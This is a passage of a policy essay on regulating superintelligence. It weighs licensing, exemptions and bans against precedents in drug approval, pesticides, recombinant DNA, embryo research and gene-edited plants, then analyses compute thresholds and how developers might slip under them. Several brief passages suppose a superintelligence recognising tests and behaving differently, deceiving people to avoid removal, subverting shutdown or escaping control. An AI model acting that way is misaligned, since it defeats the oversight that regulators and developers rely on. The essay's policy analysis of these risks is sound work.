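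The pharmacologist William Wardell made a more persuasive case by comparing individual drugs in Britain and the United States. He concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their country's stricter approach. In 1974 a senior FDA official retracted the agency's earlier denials of a drug lag, and Wardell testified that the agency's performance had improved markedly. An AI licensing body would be easier to correct if it published its refusals, because critics could then point to particular systems.

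Reviews can also be slow when there is little left to learn about a product. In 1984 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each generic copy of an existing drug but set no penalty for missing the deadline. Mulligan reports that the median wait was 42 months by 2015.

### The error rate a regulator should accept

Drug trials usually give a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever disease it is for. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the rate that would do patients the least harm. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly.

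Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in detail in an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They put the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. The harm from rejecting a drug that works was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, based on the deaths and disability each disease causes. They assumed that a new drug was equally likely to work or not, and also counted the harm to patients who take a useless drug during the trial and the harm from delaying a good one. They then used a computer to find the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

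For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark follows a simple rule. Regulators should approve the drug if the result is sufficiently more likely from a drug that works than from a useless one. The ratio they should require is:

(chance it is useless × harm of approving it) ÷ (chance it works × harm of refusing it)

For pancreatic cancer this is 0.07 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.1, so regulators should approve a drug unless the trial result is more than ten times as likely from a useless drug as from an effective one. For prostate cancer the ratio is 1.4. The best prostate trial is also larger, with 2,414 patients in each group compared with 1,027 for pancreatic cancer, so fewer useless drugs pass by luck. The exact percentages depend on rough estimates, such as a single figure for the harm from side effects across all diseases.

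### The same calculation for AI

For AI, the ratio compares how likely a safe system is to produce the test results with how likely a dangerous one is. Suppose one chest-scan model in ten is defective, and approving a defective model does nine times as much harm as refusing a safe one. The required ratio is (0.1 × 9) ÷ (0.9 × 1), or 1, so any result that is more likely from a safe model than from a defective one is enough for approval. If safe models pass a test 90% of the time and defective ones pass 10% of the time, a single pass gives a ratio of 9, well above the requirement.

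Now suppose a candidate superintelligence is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A dangerous one would kill all eight billion people. A safe one would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, so refusing it for a year would result in 30 million preventable deaths. The required ratio is eight billion divided by 30 million, or about 270. Passing three independent tests like the one above would give a ratio of 729.

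If 2% of dangerous systems can pass every test, a safe system can be at most 50 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, because its chance of passing can't exceed 100%. Officials should then refuse the system however many of these tests it passes, and wait for better tests.

Someone who expected the refusal to last ten years would count 300 million lost lives, and the required ratio would drop to about 27. Two passes would then be enough, because a safe system would pass both tests 81% of the time and a dangerous one about 2.7% of the time, a ratio of 30. The required ratio rises again for someone who also values the future generations that extinction would prevent, or who thinks the system is more likely to be dangerous. So people who agree about how good the tests are can still reasonably disagree about whether to approve the system.

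If exempt narrow AI could prevent 90% of those 300 million deaths, refusing the superintelligence for ten years would lead to only 30 million deaths, and the required ratio would return to about 270. The best reply to the objection that a ban forgoes the benefits of AI is therefore that exempt systems can provide many of them. The more they provide, the less there is to gain from taking a chance on a dangerous system. This reply is much weaker if curing most diseases requires superintelligence.

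Delay also carries risks. Mulligan points out that patients waiting for a drug may turn to untested substitutes. Likewise, doctors who could not get a specialised imaging model might upload scans to a general chatbot. An exemption for diagnostic models would avoid this, provided medical regulators still checked whether the models worked.

### Incumbents, power and open research

Licensing can protect established companies. An application that costs $2 million adds 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but doubles the cost of a $2 million one. Drug companies have profited from their rivals' delays. After the FDA made competition a priority in 2017, it approved 73 generic drugs a month, up from 54. Shares in Teva, which held more generic approvals than any other company, fell sharply that summer, and its chief executive cited the extra competition as a cause. A large AI company might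 lobby for tests that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

A categorical exemption is the best remedy for small developers. Under MIRI's treaty, a company that stayed below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval for its training runs. But as algorithms improve, officials may have to lower that threshold to keep dangerous systems from being exempt, and more small companies would then need licenses. An exemption also doesn't help a new company that wants to compete with the largest developers. Longstreth and colleagues suggest funding the NRC through general taxes instead of application fees, and an AI licensing body could be funded the same way. A ban would limit incumbents' advantage in one respect, since they could not build superintelligence either.

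Ball's fear that a single authorised group would become a monopoly is harder to answer. Supporters of licensing can reply that the cost of computing already concentrates advanced AI in a few companies, and that a ban would stop all of them from building the most powerful system. Officials would also find it harder to favour particular companies if they had to publish reasons for their decisions and companies could appeal. These safeguards would help much less if governments eventually allowed one project to build superintelligence, because whoever controlled that project would have no rival.

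Licensing would also restrict open research. If a licence requires a model to stay in named data centres so that officials can still shut it down, its developer cannot publish the parameters for others to download, study and modify. An exemption for small models would protect much academic work, and outside researchers could study larger models inside the developers' data centres. Developers should not choose which researchers get access, though, because they could exclude their critics.

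A compute exemption would not protect all research, because someone can discover a more efficient training method in a small experiment and publish it for others to use in a large one. Lawmakers could exempt research on understanding and controlling models, but this would make the ban easier to evade, because some of the findings would also help developers make models more capable. Restricting those findings would block some safety research.

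## Fields that have used both exemptions and licences

Regulators have applied both case-by-case review and fixed categories to the same technology in four fields, either at the same time or one after the other: the pesticide methyl bromide, recombinant DNA, human embryo research and gene-edited plants. These cases are easier to learn from than a comparison between an exemption in one industry and a licence in another, because the industries differ in so many other ways.

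### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil, timber and stored food, but also destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, but left two ways to keep using it. Quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which stop pests from travelling with traded goods, do not count towards a country's limit. Any other use requires a "critical use exemption", which despite its name works like a one-year licence.

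To get a critical-use exemption for methyl bromide, applicants have to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that they have no feasible substitute, and somebody has to be researching one. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Methyl Bromide*, American users apply by 15 September each year, and the government reviews the applications before seeking authorisation under the Montreal Protocol. An international committee of experts assesses each country's request. For quarantine treatments, distributors and applicators mainly have to report what they use and keep records.

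| Year | Critical uses approved for the United States (tonnes) | Quarantine and pre-shipment use worldwide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | around 10,000 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | around 10,000 |
| 2011 | 2,055 | around 10,000 |
| 2014 | 442 | around 10,000 |
| 2016 | 235 | around 10,000 |
| 2017 onwards | 0 | around 10,000 |

The treaty's parties approved about 16,000 tonnes of critical uses worldwide for 2005, more than the quarantine total. According to the Ozone Secretariat (2024), which administers the treaty, critical uses had fallen below 40 tonnes by 2024, and the experts were assessing what appeared to be the last request. Exempt quarantine use was then about 250 times as large as critical use.

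The difference exists partly because some quarantine users have few substitutes. The importing country decides which treatments it accepts, so a log exporter can't switch to another method if that country requires methyl bromide. Wrongly refusing a quarantine use could also let a new pest into a country's forests.

But a lack of substitutes explains only part of it. The Ozone Secretariat (2019) reported that some countries had cut quarantine use by 50 to 100%, about 3,500 tonnes in total, but growth elsewhere cancelled out the reduction. The European Union ended its own quarantine use in 2010. Wooden pallets and crates, among the largest uses, can be heat-treated instead under the same international standard.

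Soil treatment allows a closer comparison because some of it is exempt and some needs approval. American nurseries can count it as a quarantine use when official rules require their plants to be free of pests. Australian strawberry nurseries had to apply for a critical use instead, for about 30 tonnes a year. So whether a nursery had to keep looking for a substitute depended on the legal category as well as the pest. But the Australian nurseries were still applying in the 2020s, which suggests that yearly review cannot produce a substitute where the science is difficult.

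The main lesson for an AI ban is that exempt users may have no reason to move to something safer, so exemptions could be set to expire unless officials renew them. Otherwise the comparison is loose. Each tonne of methyl bromide does a small and fairly predictable amount of damage, from which the ozone layer can recover, and a tonne released in 2024 is no more harmful than one released in 2005. An exempt class of AI could contain much more capable systems after twenty years, and a single one might cause a catastrophe.

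### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources, often to grow it in bacteria. In a draft environmental statement, NIH (1976) listed alternatives to its new guidelines for this work, including having no guidelines and considering every project individually. The guidelines it issued that June prohibited some experiments, such as releasing modified organisms into the environment, and sorted the rest by the precautions they needed. A local committee and the NIH still reviewed each project.

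The guidelines applied to NIH-funded research, and other federal agencies adopted them. Congress considered extending them to private industry but never did, although many companies submitted their projects voluntarily.

The NIH then moved more and more work out of review:

- In December 1978 it exempted several classes of experiment, covering perhaps a third of the work. One class combined DNA only from species that already exchange it in nature. The revision also let the NIH director exempt further classes that posed no significant risk.
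- In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. About 80% of all studies used that strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).
- In 1981 it exempted most K-12 experiments altogether, along with most work in baker's yeast.

Scientists had tested the danger before most of these changes. They found that K-12 survived only briefly in the guts of human volunteers. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, infectious-disease experts concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to make the strain capable of causing an epidemic. NIH researchers then tested something closer to a worst case in a maximum-containment laboratory, giving mice K-12 that carried the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily. Almost none of the mice became infected.

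Critics replied that the experts at Falmouth had concentrated on epidemics rather than the health of laboratory workers, and that one virus in one strain could not represent every combination. Scientists who found the rules tedious and companies that hoped to make insulin in bacteria also pressed for change. Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* a mock telegram from the Vatican celebrating the end of the "long struggle" to revise the rules.

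Even so, the loosening mostly reflected learning rather than erosion, because the evidence concerned the danger the guidelines were meant to prevent, and much of it came before the exemptions. It also helped that the NIH published proposed changes for comment, an advisory committee debated them in public, and the director made the final decision. In December 1978 the committee gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.

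The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2022) shows that some experiments still need individual approval from both the NIH and a local committee before they begin, such as deliberately giving certain microbes resistance to useful drugs. For gene therapy, individual review narrowed in stages. The NIH's committee at first reviewed every trial, then only those with a new method or target disease, and NIH (1996) proposed to leave all approvals to the FDA.

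The K-12 exemption depended on a well-studied host, so the purpose of an experiment mattered less. An AI law could similarly exempt anything developers build on a named small model that officials have tested thoroughly. The law would need exceptions, as the K-12 exemption did for toxins and dangerous pathogens, because developers could make the model far more capable by adding tools or training.

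AI differs from genetic engineering most in how safety can be tested. Researchers could put a dangerous virus into E. coli K-12 and observe the result, because a maximum-containment laboratory would hold it even if they were wrong about the risk. Nobody is sure they could contain a superintelligence during such a test. A superintelligence might also recognise that it was being tested and behave differently, which K-12 could not do.

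### Human embryo research

British researchers may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak (an early sign of the body's layout) if that comes first. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) calls this limit a key feature of how Britain governs embryo research. Projects within the limit still need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The fixed category here is a prohibition, and the HFEA reviews all projects that fall outside it.

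A 1984 committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the 14-day limit on human embryo research, and Parliament enacted it in 1990. Warnock wanted a number because "everyone can count up to 14", a remark quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). An inspector can check the date in a laboratory's records without deciding when an embryo acquires moral importance.

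For about thirty years, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos hardly restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. It began to matter in 2016, when two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines had prohibited longer experiments, dropped the limit without setting a new one. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Limit on lab-grown human embryos dropped by stem-cell body*, the ISSCR recommended considering each proposal individually, with several phases of review to decide when the experiment must stop.

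The society's guidelines influence journals and funders but are not binding. Courthouse News noted at the time that Britain and Australia had put the 14-day limit into law, while the United States had not. Legislatures have moved more slowly than the society. According to BBC Science Focus, the 14-day rule still governs embryo research in most countries, including Japan, China and the Netherlands, while Germany and Russia allow no such research.

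British advisers have recommended extending the time limit on human embryo research rather than abolishing it. The HFEA recommended 28 days in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended 30 days, after holding public dialogues that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Parliament would have to amend the law before either recommendation could take effect.

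Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* disagree about what is driving the push to extend the limit. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, observes that the limit restricted almost nobody when Parliament adopted it, and scientists began calling for an extension once it seemed possible to grow embryos for longer. She adds that the scientists promising medical benefits also have the most to gain. Norah Fogarty of King's College London supports a 30-day limit, which would let researchers study the stages at which miscarriages and congenital conditions arise, but she agrees that the decision is an ethical one for society.

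Neither argument relies on new evidence that growing an embryo for longer wrongs it less than previously thought. If the limit exists only to prevent that wrong, relaxing it without such evidence looks like erosion. If Parliament meant it as a compromise between respect for embryos and the value of research, a larger expected benefit from research is a legitimate reason to move it. Lawmakers who write a fixed limit into an AI ban could avoid this dispute by recording its purpose.

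Researchers have also found a way around the 14-day limit on growing embryos. Since 2023 they have built structures from stem cells that resemble embryos about 14 days old. British law does not treat these as embryos, so the limit doesn't apply. Under a voluntary code from 2024, scientists are supposed to submit each project to an oversight committee instead. Scher and colleagues chose a broad definition of AI to prevent this kind of evasion.

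Like the 14-day limit on embryo research, a superintelligence ban would prohibit something before anyone could do it. Companies that cannot yet build a superintelligence lose little by accepting a ban, but they would have much more reason to oppose it once they thought they could. The embryo rule is easier to keep in other respects. An embryo's age can be measured exactly, rival laboratories gain no military advantage by breaking the rule, and growing an embryo for one day too long does not endanger anybody else.

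### Gene-edited plants in the United States

The US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) has regulated genetically engineered plants since 1987. Its original regulations apply mainly to plants that contain material from a "plant pest". These regulations covered most engineered plants at first, because the usual technique relied on a bacterium that infects plants. Developers must get a permit or, in some cases, just notify the agency before they grow such a plant outdoors or move it between states. They can also submit data on the plant's risks and petition APHIS to stop regulating it.

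Gene editing made this category a poor fit because it can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without leaving any pest material behind. In 2016, for example, APHIS told the developer of a mushroom edited to resist browning that it needed no permit. The original regulations thus exempted many edited plants by accident, while a plant with the same trait could need a full petition if its developer had used the bacterium.

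APHIS tried for years to replace them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the agency began in 2004, proposed a rule in 2008 that drew more than 88,000 comments, withdrew it in 2015, and proposed and withdrew another in 2017. Its final rule, in May 2020, exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)* justifies this on the grounds that such plants are unlikely to pose more pest risk than conventional ones. The rule also exempted new plants that combined a crop, a trait and a biological mechanism that the agency had already judged safe.

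Developers could either decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, much as American food companies do with additives, or ask for written confirmation. More than 200 crops went through the new process in four years, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update*. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) reports that certain reviews took about 41 days on average.

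Farm, food-safety and environmental groups sued. On 2 December 2024 the court struck down the whole rule as arbitrary, partly because APHIS had not properly analysed conflicting scientific evidence. The agency had also said in 2008 and 2017 that it needed to assess whether engineered plants might become harmful weeds, but in 2020 it decided not to include that authority in the new rule.

The court declined to apply its ruling retroactively because APHIS had already exempted at least 99 plants, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. But new plants came under the old regulations again. In slides from 2026, APHIS complains that developers now need a petition for every new "transformation event" (a separate insertion of DNA), even when the agency has already reviewed the same product.

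APHIS is trying to restore some exemptions. In June 2026 it sent a new rule to the White House for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB*, 2026). The rule would exempt products that APHIS has already reviewed, and plants and microbes that the Environmental Protection Agency already regulates. APHIS also continues to review products individually. On 9 November it announced a petition for a genetically engineered corn (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

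APHIS returned to case-by-case review because a court objected to how it had justified its decision, not because an exempt plant was found to be dangerous. If an agency wrote the exemptions from a superintelligence ban, it would need to answer contrary evidence in detail, or a court might remove them all at once. The law should also specify what would then happen to systems already in use, because letting 99 research agents keep their status might not be tolerable, even though letting 99 plants keep theirs seems to be.

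### The EU's two categories

The European Union went in the other direction. In 2018 its highest court ruled that plants made with new gene-editing techniques were genetically modified organisms, so each needed a risk assessment and authorisation. A new regulation divides these plants into two categories. The European Parliament approved it on 17 June 2026, and it entered into force on 16 July, according to *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026).

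Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that could also arise through conventional breeding. Once an authority verifies that a plant qualifies, the law treats it like a conventional one. Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* adds that Category 1 seed must carry a label, that a public database will list each variety, and that member states can't opt out. Category 2 plants, which have more extensive changes, still need individual risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, and a member state may forbid farmers to grow them.

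Most of the regulation does not apply yet. The European Commission must adopt the detailed measures by 17 July 2028, and it asked for evidence on them in August 2026. Until the new system starts, edited plants generally need the same authorisation as before.

The boundary between the categories is partly numerical. In its 2023 proposal, the European Commission allowed a category 1 plant at most 20 genetic changes of listed kinds. France's food safety agency objected that the number had no sound scientific basis, because one change can matter more than many others together. In 2024 the European Food Safety Authority replied that natural mutation and older breeding methods already produce plants with such changes, in similar numbers, which justified treating the potential risks of category 1 plants as similar to those of conventionally bred plants.

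Counting changes, like counting FLOP, can miss a small change that has a large effect. EU lawmakers also set a condition on what the plant does. EU Transition Pathways reports that they excluded herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants from category 1, however few changes the plants have. An AI exemption could similarly combine a compute threshold with a list of excluded abilities, such as automating AI research.

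Enforcement may also be similar. Laboratories often can't tell whether a small genetic change came from editing or natural mutation, so inspectors depend on what breeders disclose. Inspectors likewise can't reliably tell from a finished AI model how much compute went into it. But the consequences of a mistake are very different. An unwanted plant may be expensive to eradicate, but it grows slowly and can't deceive people to avoid removal, as a superintelligence might. Breeders have also produced altered plants for generations, so officials can compare new ones against a long safety record.

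### When regulators changed course, and why

American biologists in the late 1970s and plant regulators in the 2020s replaced individual review with exemptions in similar circumstances. Both could compare the new product with something familiar, such as DNA that species exchange in nature or a conventionally bred crop, and both were under pressure from people who wanted to work faster. Because evidence and pressure usually came together, the presence of pressure is a poor guide to whether a change was sound. The relevance and timing of the evidence are better guides. The recombinant DNA exemptions do well on both, while the US plant exemptions of 2020 did worse, at least in the court's view.

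Moves towards case-by-case review had less in common. The stem-cell society loosened its guidelines by replacing a prohibition with individual review, whereas the American court made the regulations stricter by replacing exemptions with individual review. An AI developer facing a total ban might welcome licensing for the same reason embryo researchers welcomed the society's decision, but the developer of an exempt system would see licensing as a new burden.

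Regulators rarely withdrew an exemption because exempt products had proved harmful. The closest case is the EU's decision to stop using methyl bromide in quarantine, but the gas was already known to be harmful when the exemption began. Such withdrawals may be rare because regulators chose their exemptions well. They probably did for recombinant DNA, since laboratories have carried out vast numbers of these experiments without a known epidemic. But harm may also be harder to notice under an exemption, because exempt users produce fewer records for officials to study.

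## Combining exemptions, licences and a ban in tiers

A ban on superintelligence can be part of a tiered regime that exempts some AI systems, requires a licence for others and forbids the rest. Such a regime usually sorts systems by training compute, because a developer can add up the operations planned for a run and know its tier before starting. Normally, the chest-scan model would be exempt and the research agent would need a licence or be forbidden.

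If lawmakers set the line between exemption and licence too high, dangerous systems reach users without review. Setting the line between licence and ban too low forbids safe systems that reviewers might have approved. Lawmakers who trust the reviewers can make the licensed tier wide, while those who expect reviewers to miss dangerous systems can make it narrow or omit it.

### Where seven designs draw their lines

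The middle tier of MIRI's treaty runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues leave smaller runs alone because models of that size have so far seemed harmless, and because hobbyists are unlikely to pass 10^22 by accident. They put the ceiling slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which leaves some room for better algorithms. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that ceiling. The treaty lets people keep using these models but caps further training of them at 10^23 FLOP.

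*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets the same ceiling but starts its middle tier at 10^21. Developers in that tier would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Above 10^24, governments would have to ban possession and use as well as development, so anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek-V3 would have to delete it. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people from using such models. The proposed 2023 treaty would also forbid human-level AI, however little compute went into it.

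The Sanders-Casar bill uses a compute threshold for its pause and company licensing, but its permanent ban applies to any system that meets the bill's definition of superintelligence, however much compute was used to train it. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and that afterwards any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the new department. Besides the company's charter, each system would need approval before release. According to Sanders and Casar's early summary, the department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands and the destruction of any superintelligence.

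Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It may get a hearing once Democrats take control in January, though President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto it.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would also start licensing at 10^25 FLOP. It proposes separate licences for training, large data centres and new uses of a licensed model. The plan adds tests of general intelligence to the compute threshold, and bans some abilities outright, such as improving other AI systems or breaking out of a controlled environment.

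In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sorts systems mainly by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system weak in all three would face no special requirements, and one strong in a single property would face rules on how people use it. The developer of a system strong in two would have to register before training and present a safety case before release. For a system strong in all three, officials would have to approve a safety plan before training began. Aguirre would also ban any system that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^20 operations per second, until governments agreed to lift the cap.

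Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set their threshold at 10^26 operations in S.2938, a bill they introduced in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer above that line could not release a system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would have to hand over code, data and model parameters on request. The department would report the results but could not refuse a release because of them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

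S.2938 defines superintelligence but does not ban it. The definition covers systems that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or outperform humans at most tasks, and might be able to modify themselves in ways that could escape human control. A system that outperformed everyone at most tasks but could not modify itself would not meet this definition, though it would be illegal under the Sanders-Casar bill.

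| Design | No approval needed | Approval or other duties | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Runs up to 10^22 | Approval from 10^22 to 10^24, or to 10^23 for further training of older models | Runs above those ceilings |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Systems up to 10^21 | Evidence of safeguards from 10^21 to 10^24 | Systems above 10^24, and human-level AI of any size |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Systems below 10^25 | Pause from 10^25, then a charter and approval before release | Superintelligence of any size |
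| *A Narrow Path* | Systems below 10^25 that also score low on tests of general intelligence | Training licence | Systems with listed abilities |
| Aguirre's tiers | Systems weak in all three properties | Duties that grow with each strong property | Above 10^27, or 10^20 operations per second in use |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models of any size | Extra duties, presumed above 10^25 | None based on compute |
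| S.2938 | Systems up to 10^26 | Compulsory testing above 10^26 | None |

The designs would treat the same project differently. Both treaties would forbid a company from training a new research agent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the company would have to wait for the department to open and then get a charter. *A Narrow Path* would require a training licence, and Aguirre would require approval because the agent is strong in all three properties. In the EU, the company would have to notify the European Commission and manage the model's risks, but would not need permission. S.2938 would not apply.

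### How a threshold ages

A compute threshold becomes less strict over time if developers learn to get more ability from each operation. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* every year. A run of size *T* will then match a run of size *C* today after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *T*) ÷ ln(*r*)

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP will match one of 10^26 FLOP today in about 4.2 years (ln(100) ÷ ln(3)). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take about 2.6 years.

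| Size of run (FLOP) | Years to match today's 10^26 run, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| 10^23 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10^25 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The 10^22 line matters most for secret projects, because nobody has to report a run below it. On these figures, within five to eight and a half years, a laboratory with sixteen H100 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10^26 models in about a week, without telling anyone. The formula probably exaggerates how fast small runs improve, since some new methods help only at large scale. It also leaves out sudden jumps, which could make this possible sooner.

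As Ball warns, a fixed threshold will also cover more and more models. Officials could then spend their time reviewing familiar products while more efficient and more capable models stayed below the threshold.

### Whether 10^26 still catches the frontier

The higher triggers would already miss some frontier models at one leading company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that a colleague of his clarified that this figure includes later training as well as pretraining.

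S.2938 would therefore have required no testing of most Claude models released in the year after its introduction. The 10^26 figure also appears in Biden's executive order, Romney's bill and Salvador's scheme, so they would all have the same gap. A 10^25 trigger would cover more of these models, but Kaplan adds that many used considerably less than 10^26, and some may have used less than 10^25.

The largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" does not rule this out for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is probably Mythos 5. If that is right, the model narrowly exceeded Aguirre's cap of 10^27. But Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. A regulator without access to the company's records could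 easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to put a model in the wrong tier.

backslashN worries that these figures are bad news for any agreement that relies on watching large computers. MIRI's own assumptions give an idea of the scale. Sixteen H100 chips would need about 200 years for a run of 10^26, so a small laboratory is no threat yet. Ten thousand chips would need about four months, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of that size. After two more years of threefold progress, about 1,100 chips could produce the same ability in the same time. Scher and colleagues call it unclear whether agencies could find a site with 1,000.

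### Getting under the line

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to stop just short of it. A developer who uses 90% of the permitted compute loses little, because if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they will make up the difference in about five weeks. Lawmakers should expect many training runs to end slightly below any threshold, and should set it where they would be comfortable with all the models those runs produce.

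The unit of measurement can also matter. Miotti and Wasil define a floating-point operation as a 32-bit one, but developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could argue that little of its training run counts. MIRI's treaty avoids this problem by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

Distillation is harder to stop. A developer has a large model produce answers or worked solutions and trains a small model to imitate them. The small model can gain much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the small one takes 5 × 10^21. MIRI's treaty appears to count only the second run, which needs no approval because it is below 10^22 FLOP.

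*Keep the Future Human* closes this gap by adding up all the computation that led to a model's output, including the training of any other AI that produced its data. The small model would count as slightly more than 5 × 10^25. But the same rule could catch the chest-scan model if its developer had used a large language model to turn radiologists' reports into labels. Aguirre stops the count wherever a person has made a "significant change" to the material. Applying the rule would therefore take judgment as well as arithmetic, for example to decide whether a radiologist who corrects one label in twenty has changed the material significantly.

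Developers can also split later training into several runs. MIRI's articles on definitions and training limit the size of each run but do not specify whether successive runs on one model count together. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 would each stay below the limit for older models but would total nine times that limit. Inspectors could notice the pattern, because every run above 10^22 needs their approval. A hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 would reach the same total without needing approval. On sixteen chips they would take about 1.8 years, so the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips is a useful second barrier. A cumulative limit for each model would be better, provided developers could not reset the count by renaming the model.

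None of the training thresholds limits how much computation a finished model can use on a task. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens (small pieces of text) that any AI agent needed to complete it. Longer tasks generally took more tokens. A test with a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it can understate what a model can do for a customer who is willing to pay for more computation. A model could therefore pass a review without any deception and later do things the reviewers never saw.

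Scher and colleagues accept this weakness because controlling how people run models would require more invasive measures. Aguirre would also limit running speed, but his limit of 10^20 operations per second is about what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed. A thousand agents that each used a thousandth of that would reach the limit only if the law treated them as one system. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together on an assignment, so they would probably count as one system. Copies serving unrelated customers probably would not, and officials would have to decide the cases in between.

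### Lowering the thresholds

If ability per operation triples every year, lawmakers could cut the thresholds each year to a third of the previous year's level. They could write this schedule into the law from the start, so that no official would have to decide on each cut and developers could plan ahead.

The schedule would soon restrict harmless systems. MIRI's ceiling would fall below 3 × 10^23, the training compute of the hypothetical protein model, in about thirteen months. Progress in training language models might not have reduced the compute needed for protein models, so the company would need an exception. After five years the 10^22 threshold would have fallen to about 4 × 10^19, which a single H100 could reach in half a day. Many students and small firms would then need approval for routine work, and the exempt tier would have lost most of its purpose.

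Nobody knows the right rate either. If the schedule assumed a threefold annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency and the true rate was sixfold, a run at the threshold after four years would have 16 times the effective compute that lawmakers intended. If there was no progress over those years, the threshold would be 81 times too strict. Somebody would have to correct the schedule, and the proposals differ on who. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, governments would review the thresholds every year in Geneva. MIRI's treaty lets its Director-General act alone for thirty days. AGORA's text of S.2938 allows the energy secretary to propose a new definition of advanced AI, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution that becomes law.

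Requiring Congress to change the threshold protects it from being quietly loosened, but is a poor way to respond to more efficient training methods. If a researcher published a method that needed a tenth of the compute to reach the same capability, the 10^26 trigger would immediately become, in effect, a 10^27 trigger until Congress lowered it.

### Measuring ability instead

A trigger based on what a system can do would not become outdated in this way. Roll Call reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The ban would apply to a small distilled model with these characteristics as much as to a giant one.

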